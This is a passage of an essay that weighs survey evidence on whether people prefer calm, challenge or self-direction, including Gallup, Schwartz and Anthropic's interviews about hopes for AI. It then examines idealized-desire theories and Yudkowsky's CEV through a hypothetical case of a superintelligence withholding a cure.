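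Philosophical training does not seem to make people's answers much more consistent. In a 2018 study by Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers contradicted themselves across versions of the experience machine thought experiment only slightly less than other people did. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others misread or ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying about a girlfriend left outside. These results give some reason to doubt that philosophers' preferences are unusual, but also reason for caution about relying on anyone's first reaction to an imaginary case.

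### What the machine leaves out

The experience machine tests whether people prefer reality to pleasure, which is a separate question from whether they prefer challenge to relief. Someone who refuses the machine may still want a quiet real life with no challenges, and someone who accepts it may want to climb simulated mountains. The thought experiment also leaves out the possibility that some people will die while others decide, because everyone can connect.

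Weijers's notes describe a change to his scenario that bears more directly on challenge. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine still made their own decisions and strove for their goals. In 2012 he told them that people in the machine only felt as if they did. If people care a great deal about real effort, the change should have made the machine much less attractive. Support for the machine fell from 60% of 124 students to 55% of 77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students may have cared little about real effort, or they may have missed one clause in a long story about somebody else.

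De Brigard's reversal would also be worth trying on the cure case. Suppose the researcher learns that a machine has secretly supplied every good idea his laboratory has had for twenty years, and that he can now ask it to stop. He may well say yes if he wants real control over his work. But suppose also that the patient is alive because of a drug that came from one of those ideas, and that he would need thirty years to find the next drug she needs alone. Nobody has surveyed people on this version, but their answers would show whether they want to keep challenges for themselves or only dislike changes to the lives they know.

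## What people in different countries say they want

If philosophers and programmers are poor guides to what everyone wants, it makes sense to ask a wider range of people. Surveys record only what people want now, but if few people want challenges today, a writer who predicts that most would come to want them has more to explain.

### A calm life or an exciting one

In 2020 the polling company Gallup asked people in 116 countries and territories, "Would you rather live an exciting life or a calm life?" Crabtree and Lai report in *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life* that 72% chose the calm life and 16% the exciting one. Joshanloo (2022), who analysed the same poll in *Mental Balance in 116 Nations*, counts 121,207 people, with about a thousand in a typical country.

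More people chose the calm life in every region. These averages give more weight to countries with more people.

| Region | Calm life | Exciting life | Difference (points) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 85% | 10% | 75 | 3% |
| Latin America | 82% | 15% | 67 | 3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77% | 15% | 62 | 7% |
| US and Canada | 75% | 22% | 53 | 3% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 73% | 22% | 51 | 5% |
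| Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia | 73% | 23% | 50 | 4% |
| Eastern Europe | 71% | 21% | 50 | 8% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 70% | 18% | 52 | 12% |
| Western Europe | 68% | 24% | 44 | 7% |
| Southeast Asia | 68% | 21% | 47 | 9% |
| South Asia | 56% | 16% | 40 | 24% |

South Asia has the lowest figure for calm because nearly a quarter of people there answered "both", not because they want excitement. The questionnaire lists "both" in brackets, next to "don't know" and "refused", so people probably had to volunteer it. If interviewers had offered it, more people in other regions might have chosen it too.

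In 114 of the 116 places, more people preferred a calm life than an exciting one, by at least 15 percentage points. The exceptions were Georgia, where more people preferred an exciting life, and Vietnam, where people had no clear preference. World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* reports that 44.8% of people chose calm in Georgia and 37.5% in Vietnam. The share was also below half in Kyrgyzstan, Israel and Cambodia, and above 90% in places as different as Cameroon, Tanzania and Hong Kong.

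Most younger and older adults chose calm, but older adults did so more often. Lomas and Crabtree, in *Calmness Linked to Higher Wellbeing in Older People*, report that 64% of adults under 35 chose it, compared with 86% of those 50 and over. The gap between the sexes was smaller, at 75% of women and just under 70% of men in Joshanloo's analysis. The age gap may mean that people learn to value calm as they gain experience. It could equally be a difference between generations, since Gallup interviewed everyone at about the same time, and some older people might want a quieter life because they are tired or ill.

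### What the calm-life poll leaves open

Gallup began the interviews in March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading around the world. Crabtree and Lai acknowledge that a calm life may have seemed more appealing than usual that year. Repeating the question could have tested this, but Gallup has not done so. Lomas, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Balance and harmony in the Gallup World Poll*, explain that the 2021 questionnaire mostly asked how often people felt something, from "always" to "never", and the choice between two lives did not fit that format. In the 2022 wave, which covered 142 countries, Gallup (2023) found that 80% of people always or often feel in harmony with others, but how people feel in their current lives is weak evidence of which life they would choose.

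The wording of the question also caused problems. Lomas and colleagues describe testing a first version on about ten people in each of seven countries. It asked whether people would rather feel contentment or excitement most days. In some languages "excitement" sounded sexual, nearly half of the Tunisians could not answer, and all the Ethiopians chose excitement. Gallup then switched to asking about a calm or an exciting life. The trials were tiny, but they suggest that people's answers depend a good deal on the wording.

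People may want calm because they lack security. The World Happiness Report chapter found that people in richer countries were more likely to prefer an exciting life (the correlation between that preference and national income per person was 0.37). It suggests that people who feel secure are freer to look for excitement, while people in poorer countries see calm as a haven. If so, a superintelligence that made everyone safe and prosperous would lead more people to want excitement, and today's answers would understate how many.

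This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With a correlation of 0.37, income accounts for about 14% of the variation between countries. The correlation for the calm life was only −0.21. Joshanloo, using a somewhat different income measure, found −0.15, which could easily be chance. He concludes that researchers do not yet know much about why countries differ. Three-quarters of people in the US and Canada, which are already rich, still chose calm.

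The poll's main limitation is that excitement is not the same as challenge. A mathematician can live quietly while working on one problem for ten years, and a gambler's life can be very exciting but take little skill. The researcher in the cure case might well have told Gallup that he wanted a calm life. The question also leaves out what the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate call a psychologically rich life, one full of varied and interesting experiences. So the poll is good evidence that many people want calm, not only the philosophers and rabbis who praised it, but weak evidence that people would be glad to have no hard problems.

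### Which feelings people prize

Psychologists had studied a similar question for years before Gallup's poll, mostly by comparing Americans with East Asians. *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) distinguishes how people feel from how they would like to feel, which it calls "ideal affect". After allowing for differences in actual feelings, it found that European Americans valued excitement and similar states more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and calm and similar states less. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) report that Chinese Americans came in between, valuing excitement more than people in Hong Kong did and calm more than European Americans did.

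Tsai, Louie and Chen (2007) note that many of these comparisons used college students. They attribute the differences to people's goals in dealing with others. Excitement is more useful to people who want to influence others, while calm is more useful to those who want to adjust to them. In a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, Tsai adds that personality explains more than culture about how people actually feel, while culture explains more about how they would like to feel.

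This extends the projection objection, which is usually about temperament, to culture. An American who assumes that everyone would like an energetic future may be projecting his culture as well as his temperament. It also makes extrapolation harder to picture. If people get their ideals partly from those around them, the ideals they would have after growing up farther together could depend on whom they grew up with.

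These studies are compatible with Gallup's finding that Americans prefer calm by more than three to one, because Tsai and her colleagues compared groups with each other. European Americans can value excitement more than people in Hong Kong do and still prefer a calm life overall. In East Asia, 85% preferred calm, the highest share of any region, which fits Tsai's results well.

*Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a study of Japan and Brazil, cites research in which people in Latin American cultures value lively feelings over calm ones because they build relationships by expressing lively feelings. Yet 82% of Latin Americans told Gallup they would rather live a calm life. Perhaps they want lively company and calm circumstances. The World Happiness Report chapter points out that "calm" can describe either a state of mind or the conditions someone lives in.

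### Choosing one's own goals

The case for restraint depends more on whether people want to direct their own lives, and there is better evidence about that. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a questionnaire in which people rated more than fifty values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (unimportant) to 7 (supremely important). The researchers grouped most of the values into ten types and adjusted the averages, because people in some countries rate everything higher.

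The data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 college students in 54.

| Type of value | What it covers | 13 countries | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action: choosing, creating, exploring | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
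| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
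| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Self-direction ranks second or ties for second in every set, while stimulation ranks eighth or ninth. Ratings were surprisingly similar across the 13 national samples, with a median correlation of 0.92 between one country's ratings and the average of the others. So wanting to steer one's life is common even where wanting excitement is not, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that people want to steer their own futures.

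The low score for stimulation doesn't necessarily mean that people don't want challenge. Although the definition of stimulation includes the word "challenge", the researchers measured it by how much people valued being daring, having a varied life and having an exciting life. Someone who wants to spend forty years getting better at the cello would probably score low on all three. Most writers on restraint want to protect the challenges that people choose for themselves. These fall largely under self-direction, which people rate highly and which includes curiosity, creativity and choosing one's own goals.

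The exceptions were all the black African samples and the students in Fiji and the Philippines, who rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the African respondents grew up in large households, with more than ten people on average, where daily life depends on obeying rules and nobody has much privacy. Some respondents in Africa and Fiji may also have struggled with such an abstract questionnaire. Still, these results are a reason not to call the wish for self-direction universal. It is also unclear whether these respondents would come to value self-direction more if they had more room and privacy. If so, their present ratings are partly a result of having few options.

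Schwartz and Bardi explain the general ranking by what groups need from their members. A group does well if its members think for themselves and find better ways to get things done, so parents and teachers encourage self-direction. A taste for excitement mainly benefits the person who has it, so people make little effort to teach it. This explanation is a problem for those who want a superintelligence to show restraint. If people learn to value independent thought because someone has to solve the group's problems, that value might fade over generations once a machine solves them. But the survey also fits self-determination theory, a psychological theory cited by Schwartz and Bardi, which holds that autonomy is a basic human need. If that theory is right, people would still want to direct their own lives after the practical reason had gone.

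People can also value self-direction without wanting a machine to hold back. The labourer who decides to build a boat and the contemplative who asks for quiet are both directing their own lives, and the labourer may be delighted if a machine draws the plans. People in these samples gave their highest ratings to the welfare of those close to them, and rated everyone's welfare about as highly as their own independence. The questionnaire did not require a choice between these values, as the cure case does, but nothing in the ranking suggests that they would put their own projects ahead of other people's lives.

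### What people ask AI to do

None of the studies above mentions AI. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for Claude, its AI model, to be interviewed by Claude about what they wanted from the technology. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries, who spoke 70 languages. Claude asked about their hopes with the question, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It then put each person's answer into one of nine categories, which fall into five broader groups.

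| Kind of hope | Categories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Making room for life | Life management (13.5%), free time (11.1%), financial independence (9.7%) | 34.3% |
| Better work | Professional excellence (18.8%), entrepreneurship (8.7%) | 27.5% |
| Becoming a better person | Personal transformation (13.7%), learning and growth (8.4%) | 22.1% |
| Improving the world | Societal transformation | 9.4% |
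| Making things | Creative expression | 5.6% |

About a third of people wanted more time, money or mental space, but their reasons differed. Some wanted rest, such as an entrepreneur in Honduras who looked forward to relaxing while the AI built the wealth. One German wanted time for a different kind of effort, and complained that AI should be cleaning the windows and emptying the dishwasher so that the speaker could paint and write poetry, but was doing the reverse.

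The largest category, professional excellence, shows the same pattern. These people wanted AI to take over routine tasks so they could concentrate on complex problems and get better at their work. Together with those who hoped to start businesses, learn things or make art, they make up a little over 40% of the sample. They wanted help with challenges rather than a way to avoid them, and most would presumably object if AI took over the interesting work too.

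Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked a follow-up question about what that would make possible, they talked about family and life outside work. A worker in Colombia had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. This is reflection on a very small scale, and the question itself may have encouraged the shift away from work, because anyone asked what productivity is for will probably name something else.

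### Worries about losing control and skill

Anthropic also asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against people's hopes or values. The most common worry was that it would be unreliable (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%). Three others are closer to the case for restraint:

- Autonomy and agency worried 21.9%. This category includes AI that makes decisions without oversight, people who become passive, and pressure to use AI at all.
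- Loss of thinking skill worried 16.3%, including students who skip the learning.
- Meaning and creativity worried 11.7%, some of whom asked what humans would be for.

People could raise several worries, so these shares overlap by an unknown amount, but between 22% and 50% of the sample must have raised at least one of the three. That is a substantial minority of people who had chosen to use AI. But 11.7% worried that AI would be too restricted. They mostly meant safety rules and paternalistic filters rather than a machine that leaves problems for people to solve, though they might well resent such a machine, as Alicorn did.

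Nearly half of those who raised the worry about skill had seen it happen, and teachers and academics were two and a half to three times as likely as the average person to have seen it. Among people in skilled trades, however, 45% said that AI had helped them learn, and only 4% had seen anyone's thinking decline. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people learn because they want to, and does more harm in schools, where students can use it as a shortcut. If that is right, available help threatens the challenges people choose less than the ones someone else sets for them. These findings don't show what would happen if a machine could do everything a tradesman was trying to learn.

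Worries and hopes varied by region. In East Asia, 18% worried about losing the ability to think and 13% about meaning, both above the world figures, while fewer people than anywhere else worried about surveillance or how governments would regulate AI. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no worries, compared with 8% in North America. People in Africa, Latin America, and Central and South Asia were more likely to want AI to help them start a business, and those in Central and South Asia were also more likely to want it to teach them. North Americans more often wanted it to manage their busy lives. People in poorer regions were therefore often asking for a better chance at something difficult, which counts against the idea that only comfortable people care about challenge, although they also wanted more help with it.

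These people are not a representative sample of humanity. They all used Claude and liked it enough to spend time talking to it about itself. About 23,000 of them lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic, which sells Claude, used its own model to ask the questions and sort the answers. The magic-wand question also assumes that AI should do something for people, so those who mainly wanted it to leave them alone had no natural way to say so. Their answers are therefore much better evidence about which kinds of help people want than about whether they want AI to hold back.

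### Diseases and jobs

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026), including many who never use AI. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%), while 23% chose making life easier.

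In the interviews, by contrast, cures were only part of a category that covered 9.4% of people. The questions probably explain most of the difference. The interviewer asked what AI would do "for you" and Claude counted one hope per person, while the survey offered a list and three choices. Healthy people may not think of a cure when asked what they want for themselves, but many choose it when they see it on a list. Some interviewees did most want AI to help find a cure, including a software engineer in Poland whose daughter has a neurological disorder.

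The Americans felt differently about their own work. For most of the 14 tasks pollsters asked about, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but even for the tasks at which they rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted it kept out of their own work. The pollsters also found that 56% feared AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, a worry second only to job losses, at 64%.

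So a large part of the public seems to want machines used to cure diseases but kept out of their jobs. Yudkowsky made roughly the same distinction when he exempted cancer, but the Americans may have had a different reason for it. Someone who fears unemployment has good reason to keep AI out of her job even if the job bores her, and the survey had no question about whether people would still want to do their work if they could keep the income without it.

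People were also more willing to have AI involved in a task the better they thought it was at that task. Anthropic found that 46% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. Experience may have reassured the daily users, or the least worried people may have been the first to use AI. If experience reassured them, many workers who now want to keep their tasks might willingly hand them over to a superintelligence, and find out only afterwards whether they missed doing them.

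## How the definition of an idealized self can decide the answer

Surveys measure what people want now, but the case for restraint depends on what they would want if they were improved in some way. Someone therefore has to define the improvement. Philosophers have been trying to define it since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of his options. In the cure case, two sensible definitions of an idealized researcher can lead to opposite conclusions about whether he wants the machine to wait.

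### Testing desires and asking an adviser

Richard Brandt proposed one of the more exact definitions in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). His method tests one desire at a time. A person gathers the available facts that bear on the desire, then pictures them repeatedly, as vividly as possible, at moments when they could affect it. Brandt calls the desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. He named the process cognitive psychotherapy, though it involves no therapist and uses only facts and logic.

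Brandt expected this to work because people learn many desires by association and can unlearn them. Perhaps the researcher's father noticed him only when he won prizes. If the researcher often and vividly reminded himself that no prize would get his father's attention now, his wish to be the discoverer might fade. But if the wish persisted, it would pass the test despite its origin.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed judging what is good for a person by asking what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. This replaced the question of what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. In a LessWrong post about CEV, crazy88 and a co-author explain why the earlier question is a poor guide to what is good for her now. Someone who wants to go to the cinema has a good reason to look up the times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no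 wish to look. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

The change matters for the researcher because, once fully informed, he would already know the cure. If we ask only what he would then want for himself, his wish for the challenge disappears for the same trivial reason that someone who knows the cinema times has no wish to look them up. Railton's version lets us ask whether he would want his ignorant self to have the chance to find the cure, and he might. A defender of restraint therefore needs an idealized self who advises the ignorant one.

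An adviser may also have to limit its advice to what the actual person could take in. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that my informed self cannot reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me. Whether a desire is rational for me depends on how I could come to have it, so the advice can rely only on information that my informed self could reliably convey to me. Suppose the patient's adviser has discovered some deep reason to be glad that people found the cure unaided. If nothing could convey that reason to the patient, who has five years to live, then on Shemmer's view the adviser should not want her to wait.

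### Knowing many lives from the inside

An adviser who compares lives must know what each is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the whole approach unworkable, because we can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can leave us unable to experience another without bias. The contemplative's adviser would have to know both forty years of quiet and forty years in a busy laboratory, but having just lived the quiet years could bias the adviser into finding the laboratory merely noisy.

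Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He doubts this would help. Suddenly remembering a life after living hundreds of others may be very different from living it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. And because a person's outlook changes over time, she would have many informed selves, one for each moment, who might give conflicting advice.

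His last objection, the most alarming for the patient, is that an adviser who has known something close to perfection might conclude that the actual person is so limited that she would be better off dead. We might judge our own lives this way after an accident that caused severe mental damage, because we would compare them with what we had lost. A patient's adviser who had enjoyed centuries of perfect health could make a milder version of the same mistake, thinking so little of an ordinary human life that losing twenty-five years of one seemed a small sacrifice for somebody else's discovery.

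Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her paper. The first is that what is good for you must connect with something you care about. To understand how a tactless person hurts her friends, her adviser has to feel some empathy for them. If she has no empathy herself, she may care as little about her adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it. The researcher's adviser would also need to understand what patients go through. If that understanding requires empathy, then informing the researcher also makes him kinder, and his adviser will lean towards releasing the cure even though nobody has asked whether he wanted to be kinder.

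Her second objection is that such an adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves your tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer either.

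Norlin replies that Rosati raises vexing problems but does not prove that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know, and that she might accept the result if it means everything the person is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu tries to meet Rosati's demand for a connection with what people care about by counting a person's ideals among that person's motives. On this view, an adviser who appeals to the patient's ideals is at least appealing to one of the patient's own motives.

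Sobel's critics also point out that an adviser could be useful without being perfect. The LessWrong writer gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it depends on the premise that the adviser must never be wrong. Without that premise, an adviser may have gaps in its knowledge and sometimes contradict itself. In the discussion, a commenter says he can easily tell that Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, has a better day than Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. gwern answers that a few easy comparisons don't show we can make all of them. That is true, but the patient's comparison is easy, because we don't need to have lived as both a dying woman and a cured one to know which she would choose. Comparing the researcher's life with and without his problem is much closer to the cases that worried Sobel.

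crazy88 and the co-author make a related point in defence of CEV. An ideal-adviser theory says what being good for someone consists in, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is only a method for finding out, and a method can be good enough without being exact. They suggest extrapolating a person from various starting times and along different paths, then letting the resulting selves vote and trade with one another, an idea they take from Bostrom. This does away with the adviser who lives every life, and it gives a way to combine the conflicting voices. It may not protect people from advisers who think they would be better off dead. It also makes the choice of members important. A parliament drawn mostly from the researcher's successful futures would probably vote to keep his problem, while one that included the futures in which he fell ill himself would be less likely to.

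### Facts that move people and facts that overwhelm them

Brandt's test requires people to picture the facts in an ideally vivid way. In a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good", David Velleman objected that there is no single ideal way to picture them. We can represent the same facts in words, numbers or pictures, and from different people's viewpoints. Our desires may change with the representation, in which case Brandt's test has no single result.

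In the cure case, we could tell the researcher that 19.2 million people will die of the disease during thirty years of waiting, if it accounts for one death in a hundred. We could show him a film of one patient saying goodbye to her children. Or we could give him the diary of a scientist whose field closed overnight and who never found other work he cared about. All of this could be true and relevant. The film will probably make him want to release the cure, and the diary may make him want to keep the problem to work on. Even if we show him everything, somebody still has to decide how long he spends on each item and which he sees last, and those choices could also affect his answer.

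Allan Gibbard doubted that more vivid knowledge is always an improvement. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he points out that if we vividly imagined what was going on inside our fellow diners' bodies, we might lose all desire to eat in company. It would be strange to conclude that our wish to dine with friends had been irrational, because vivid knowledge can stop people from acting without helping them decide what to do.

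A contemplative with vivid knowledge of the world's suffering might be in this position. About two people die every second. If she felt each death as she would a friend's, she could hardly finish a thought, and what she wanted then would be poor evidence of what kind of life suits her.

Someone who favours fast help can answer that the two cases differ, because digestion is irrelevant to the pleasure of a friend's company, while the patients' suffering is central to whether we should withhold a cure. That seems right, but it means we need a view of which facts ought to move people before we can say whether an adviser has been informed or merely upset. People who disagree about restraint are likely to disagree about which facts those are too.

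### Why improve anyone's wishes?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), which gwern's page quotes, David Enoch asks what justifies correcting people's wishes, as ideal-adviser theories do. We keep a watch's batteries charged because we want it to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. On most ideal-adviser theories, people's wishes make things good for them and don't merely detect what is good. Enoch thinks such theories therefore lack the natural reason for correcting the wishes first.

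Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) addresses this charge with the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Cases like hers suggest a reason to inform people even if their wishes do create value, since she wants the marriage as she imagines it, and that marriage isn't available. Norlin's review mentions colour as another model. Even accounts that define colour by how things look specify good viewing conditions, since they hold that a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions.

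These replies work best for correcting mistakes of fact. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, adds that someone with full information has no reason to put off a decision in case she learns more. But he suspects that people find idealization attractive partly because they confuse it with correcting a factual mistake, such as telling someone that the gin she is about to drink is petrol. Idealizers usually also add empathy, vivid imagination or calm, and the facts alone don't settle whether to add them. Carlsmith asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?" The patient might see her death in a cool hour as one of millions in a long history of medicine, but in a hot one she would want to live. Philosophers tend to trust the cool hour, but choosing it already gives some weight to the case for waiting.

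Enoch's argument may matter less to CEV if, as crazy88 and the co-author say, CEV is only a way of finding out what is good for people. Its answer could then be accurate or inaccurate, as a watch can be about the time, but we would have no independent way to check it. If CEV's answer were that the patient would rather wait, we could compare it only with her present wishes, which the procedure was supposed to improve on, or with the result of another idealization.

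### The four operations, one at a time

The table applies each of CEV's four operations separately to each person in the cure case. "Argued" means there is a chain of reasons a reader can check. "Guess" means there is only a hunch about how someone would turn out.

| Operation | Patient | Researcher | Labourer | Contemplative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Wants the cure now (argued) | Wants it released if knowing includes feeling what patients feel (argued); guards his own work if he learns how help erodes skill (guess) | Welcomes help if he learns that he will keep an income (guess) | Wants the cure released, and less contact with the machine (guess) |
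| Thought faster | Minds the wait less, because the mind doing the thinking isn't ill (guess) | Finds the cure himself and has no problem left (argued) | Sees a way to get shorter hours without a machine (guess) | Changes little (guess) |
| Were more the person they wished | Becomes braver and offers to wait (guess) | Becomes more generous, or more tenacious (guess) | Becomes a harder worker, or a man who can sit still (guess) | Becomes more serene, or more ready to get up at night for the sick (guess) |
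| Had grown up farther together | Finds that more people care about her (guess) | Cannot ask someone he knows to wait (guess) | Picks up whatever view of work the group settles on (guess) | Learns to love projects, or teaches others to love quiet (guess) |

How knowing more would change the researcher depends on what counts as knowledge. In a comment under the post by crazy88 and the co-author, Yudkowsky describes a narrow version of knowing more. A person is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The AI builds a model of how he decides, replaces his beliefs in that model with more accurate ones, and runs the decision again. This time the result is that he refuses the bleach. But the researcher has no such false belief about his patients. He already knows that they are dying, so replacing his beliefs would teach him some biology and leave his sympathies unchanged.

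Carlsmith gives an example of a richer kind of knowledge. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation, but he is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate the money. The researcher is much like Denny. There is a good argument that the researcher would want the cure released, but only if knowing more includes vivid acquaintance and not just correct beliefs.

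Knowing more could also lead people to want less help. Many people who use AI already worry about losing skill, and a researcher who saw exactly how his judgement would decline after ten years of asking AI might well prefer to do his work without it. This is a reasonable guess, but wanting to protect his own judgement gives him no obvious reason to keep the cure from anyone else.

Thinking faster may distance the person who reflects from the person who suffers. Suppose the machine's model of the patient reflects for the equivalent of ten thousand years, with no symptoms. The twenty-five years that the patient stands to lose are a quarter of one percent of that time and might look trivial to the model, though they are five times as long as she will otherwise live. Thirty calendar years could just as easily seem unbearably long to a mind that fast. A modeller could give the model her symptoms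 too, but it would be cruel to create a mind that is in pain for ten thousand years, and such a mind would probably be a poor adviser. Railton's question is what the adviser would want for a woman with five years left, which helps, but the adviser still has to remember what five years are like.

If thinking faster includes thinking smarter, a sufficiently improved version of the researcher would solve the disease. This idealized self would have had the satisfaction of discovery, while the actual researcher would have had none. The idealized self might say that the search was wonderful and everyone should have one, or that it was over quickly and nobody should die so that someone can have it.

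The operation of becoming who we wish to be depends most on ideals that people already have. Yudkowsky grants that it can make a person's extrapolated wishes either more or less predictable. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But someone unsure what kind of person to become may therefore be unsure about millions of other decisions. The labourer may admire his father, who never missed a shift, and also wish he could spend a Sunday doing nothing. He would want challenges if the machine strengthened the first ideal and rest if it strengthened the second.

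Idealizing people in this way could be dangerous for the patient. Many people wish they were braver and less selfish, so an improved patient might offer to wait. The machine would then be using her courage and unselfishness as a reason to let her die. But the researcher probably wishes he were less selfish too, and if both were improved in the same way, he would refuse her offer.

Carlsmith also questions why wishes about wishes should have so much authority. In one of his examples, Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most of us side with the second wish, but he sees no neutral reason why a wish about another wish should always take priority. If the labourer longs to rest but wishes he were the sort of man who didn't, it is much less clear that removing the longing would help him.

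Yudkowsky includes growing up together partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer. A researcher who had spent years with patients would find it hard to ask one of them to wait. That would favour relief, and it is one of the more plausible guesses in the table. But people who grow up together also acquire one another's tastes. The survey evidence suggests that culture shapes which feelings people would like to have, so a group whose most persuasive members loved hard problems might raise a world of people who seek them out, and another group might raise a world of monks. Yudkowsky says that CEV may leave out some social influences, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. That exclusion is easy to accept, but a designer would also have to decide whether a brilliant speech in praise of struggle counts as education or as an influence to leave out.

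Most of the inferences supported by an argument favour giving the patient her cure. Nearly all the inferences that favour restraint are guesses, mostly about what people would want done with their own work.

### Order and strength

Applying the four operations in a different order might also give different results. Carlsmith observes that the order of experiences affects people's values in ordinary life. In his example, you meet a young doctor who admires the Stoics, follow her to another state, start reading Seneca and end up with values you would not have had if you had met someone else first. He thinks order could still matter under idealization. Two versions of a person might eventually read all the same books and have all the same experiences, but still value different things because of what they read first.

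A small model with invented numbers shows how this could happen to the researcher. In it, his attachment to the problem has strength 6 and his compassion for the patients has strength 5. One operation, vivid knowledge, adds 3 to his compassion. Another makes him more like the person he wishes he were. If he identifies with whichever motive is stronger at the time and wants less of the other, this second operation halves the weaker one.

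| Order | After the first operation | After the second operation | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then ideals | Attachment 6, compassion 8 | Attachment 3, compassion 8 | Release the cure |
| Ideals, then knowledge | Attachment 6, compassion 2.5 | Attachment 6, compassion 5.5 | Wait |

The man gives opposite answers depending on which of the two operations comes first. Their strength also matters. If vivid knowledge added 4 instead of 3, he would release the cure in either order. If, in addition, the other operation cut the weaker motive to a quarter instead of a half, he would again want to wait when that operation came first. Real motives don't have numerical strengths, and the operations might be weak enough that their order hardly matters. But a designer can't assume that they are, and Yudkowsky's paper doesn't specify how strong each operation should be. It does place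 the question of whether Fred wants a given desire to count before the question of what his extrapolated wishes call for, which resembles the second row of the model.

Carlsmith's best-known example concerns how strongly the self is idealized. A version of him with full information would be very different from him. It would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, so he calls it galaxy Joe. He imagines it showing him its ideal world, which is full of intricate mirrored machines and patterns of light that compute something he has no concept for. He asks whether the thing is conscious, and galaxy Joe says that the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a mistake of ridiculous severity. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone badly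 wrong.

A galaxy-sized version of the patient might care about neither the cure nor the challenge. The extrapolation has to stop somewhere if its answer is to have anything to do with the present patient, but any stopping point looks arbitrary. There is no obvious reason to have ten copies of her think for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a billion. Yudkowsky's proposal discounts wishes that are very distant from the present person, particularly when they call for a specific action. This limits how many actions the galaxy-sized version's wishes could require, but someone still has to choose how steep the discount should be.

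Asking the idealized person whether she approves of the process doesn't help much, because people tend to approve of whatever gave them their values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that the novel would convert him may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it he would call the change an insight. Similarly, the researcher in the top row of the table will be grateful that he learned about the patients first, and his double in the bottom row will be grateful that he worked out his ideals before anyone played on his feelings.

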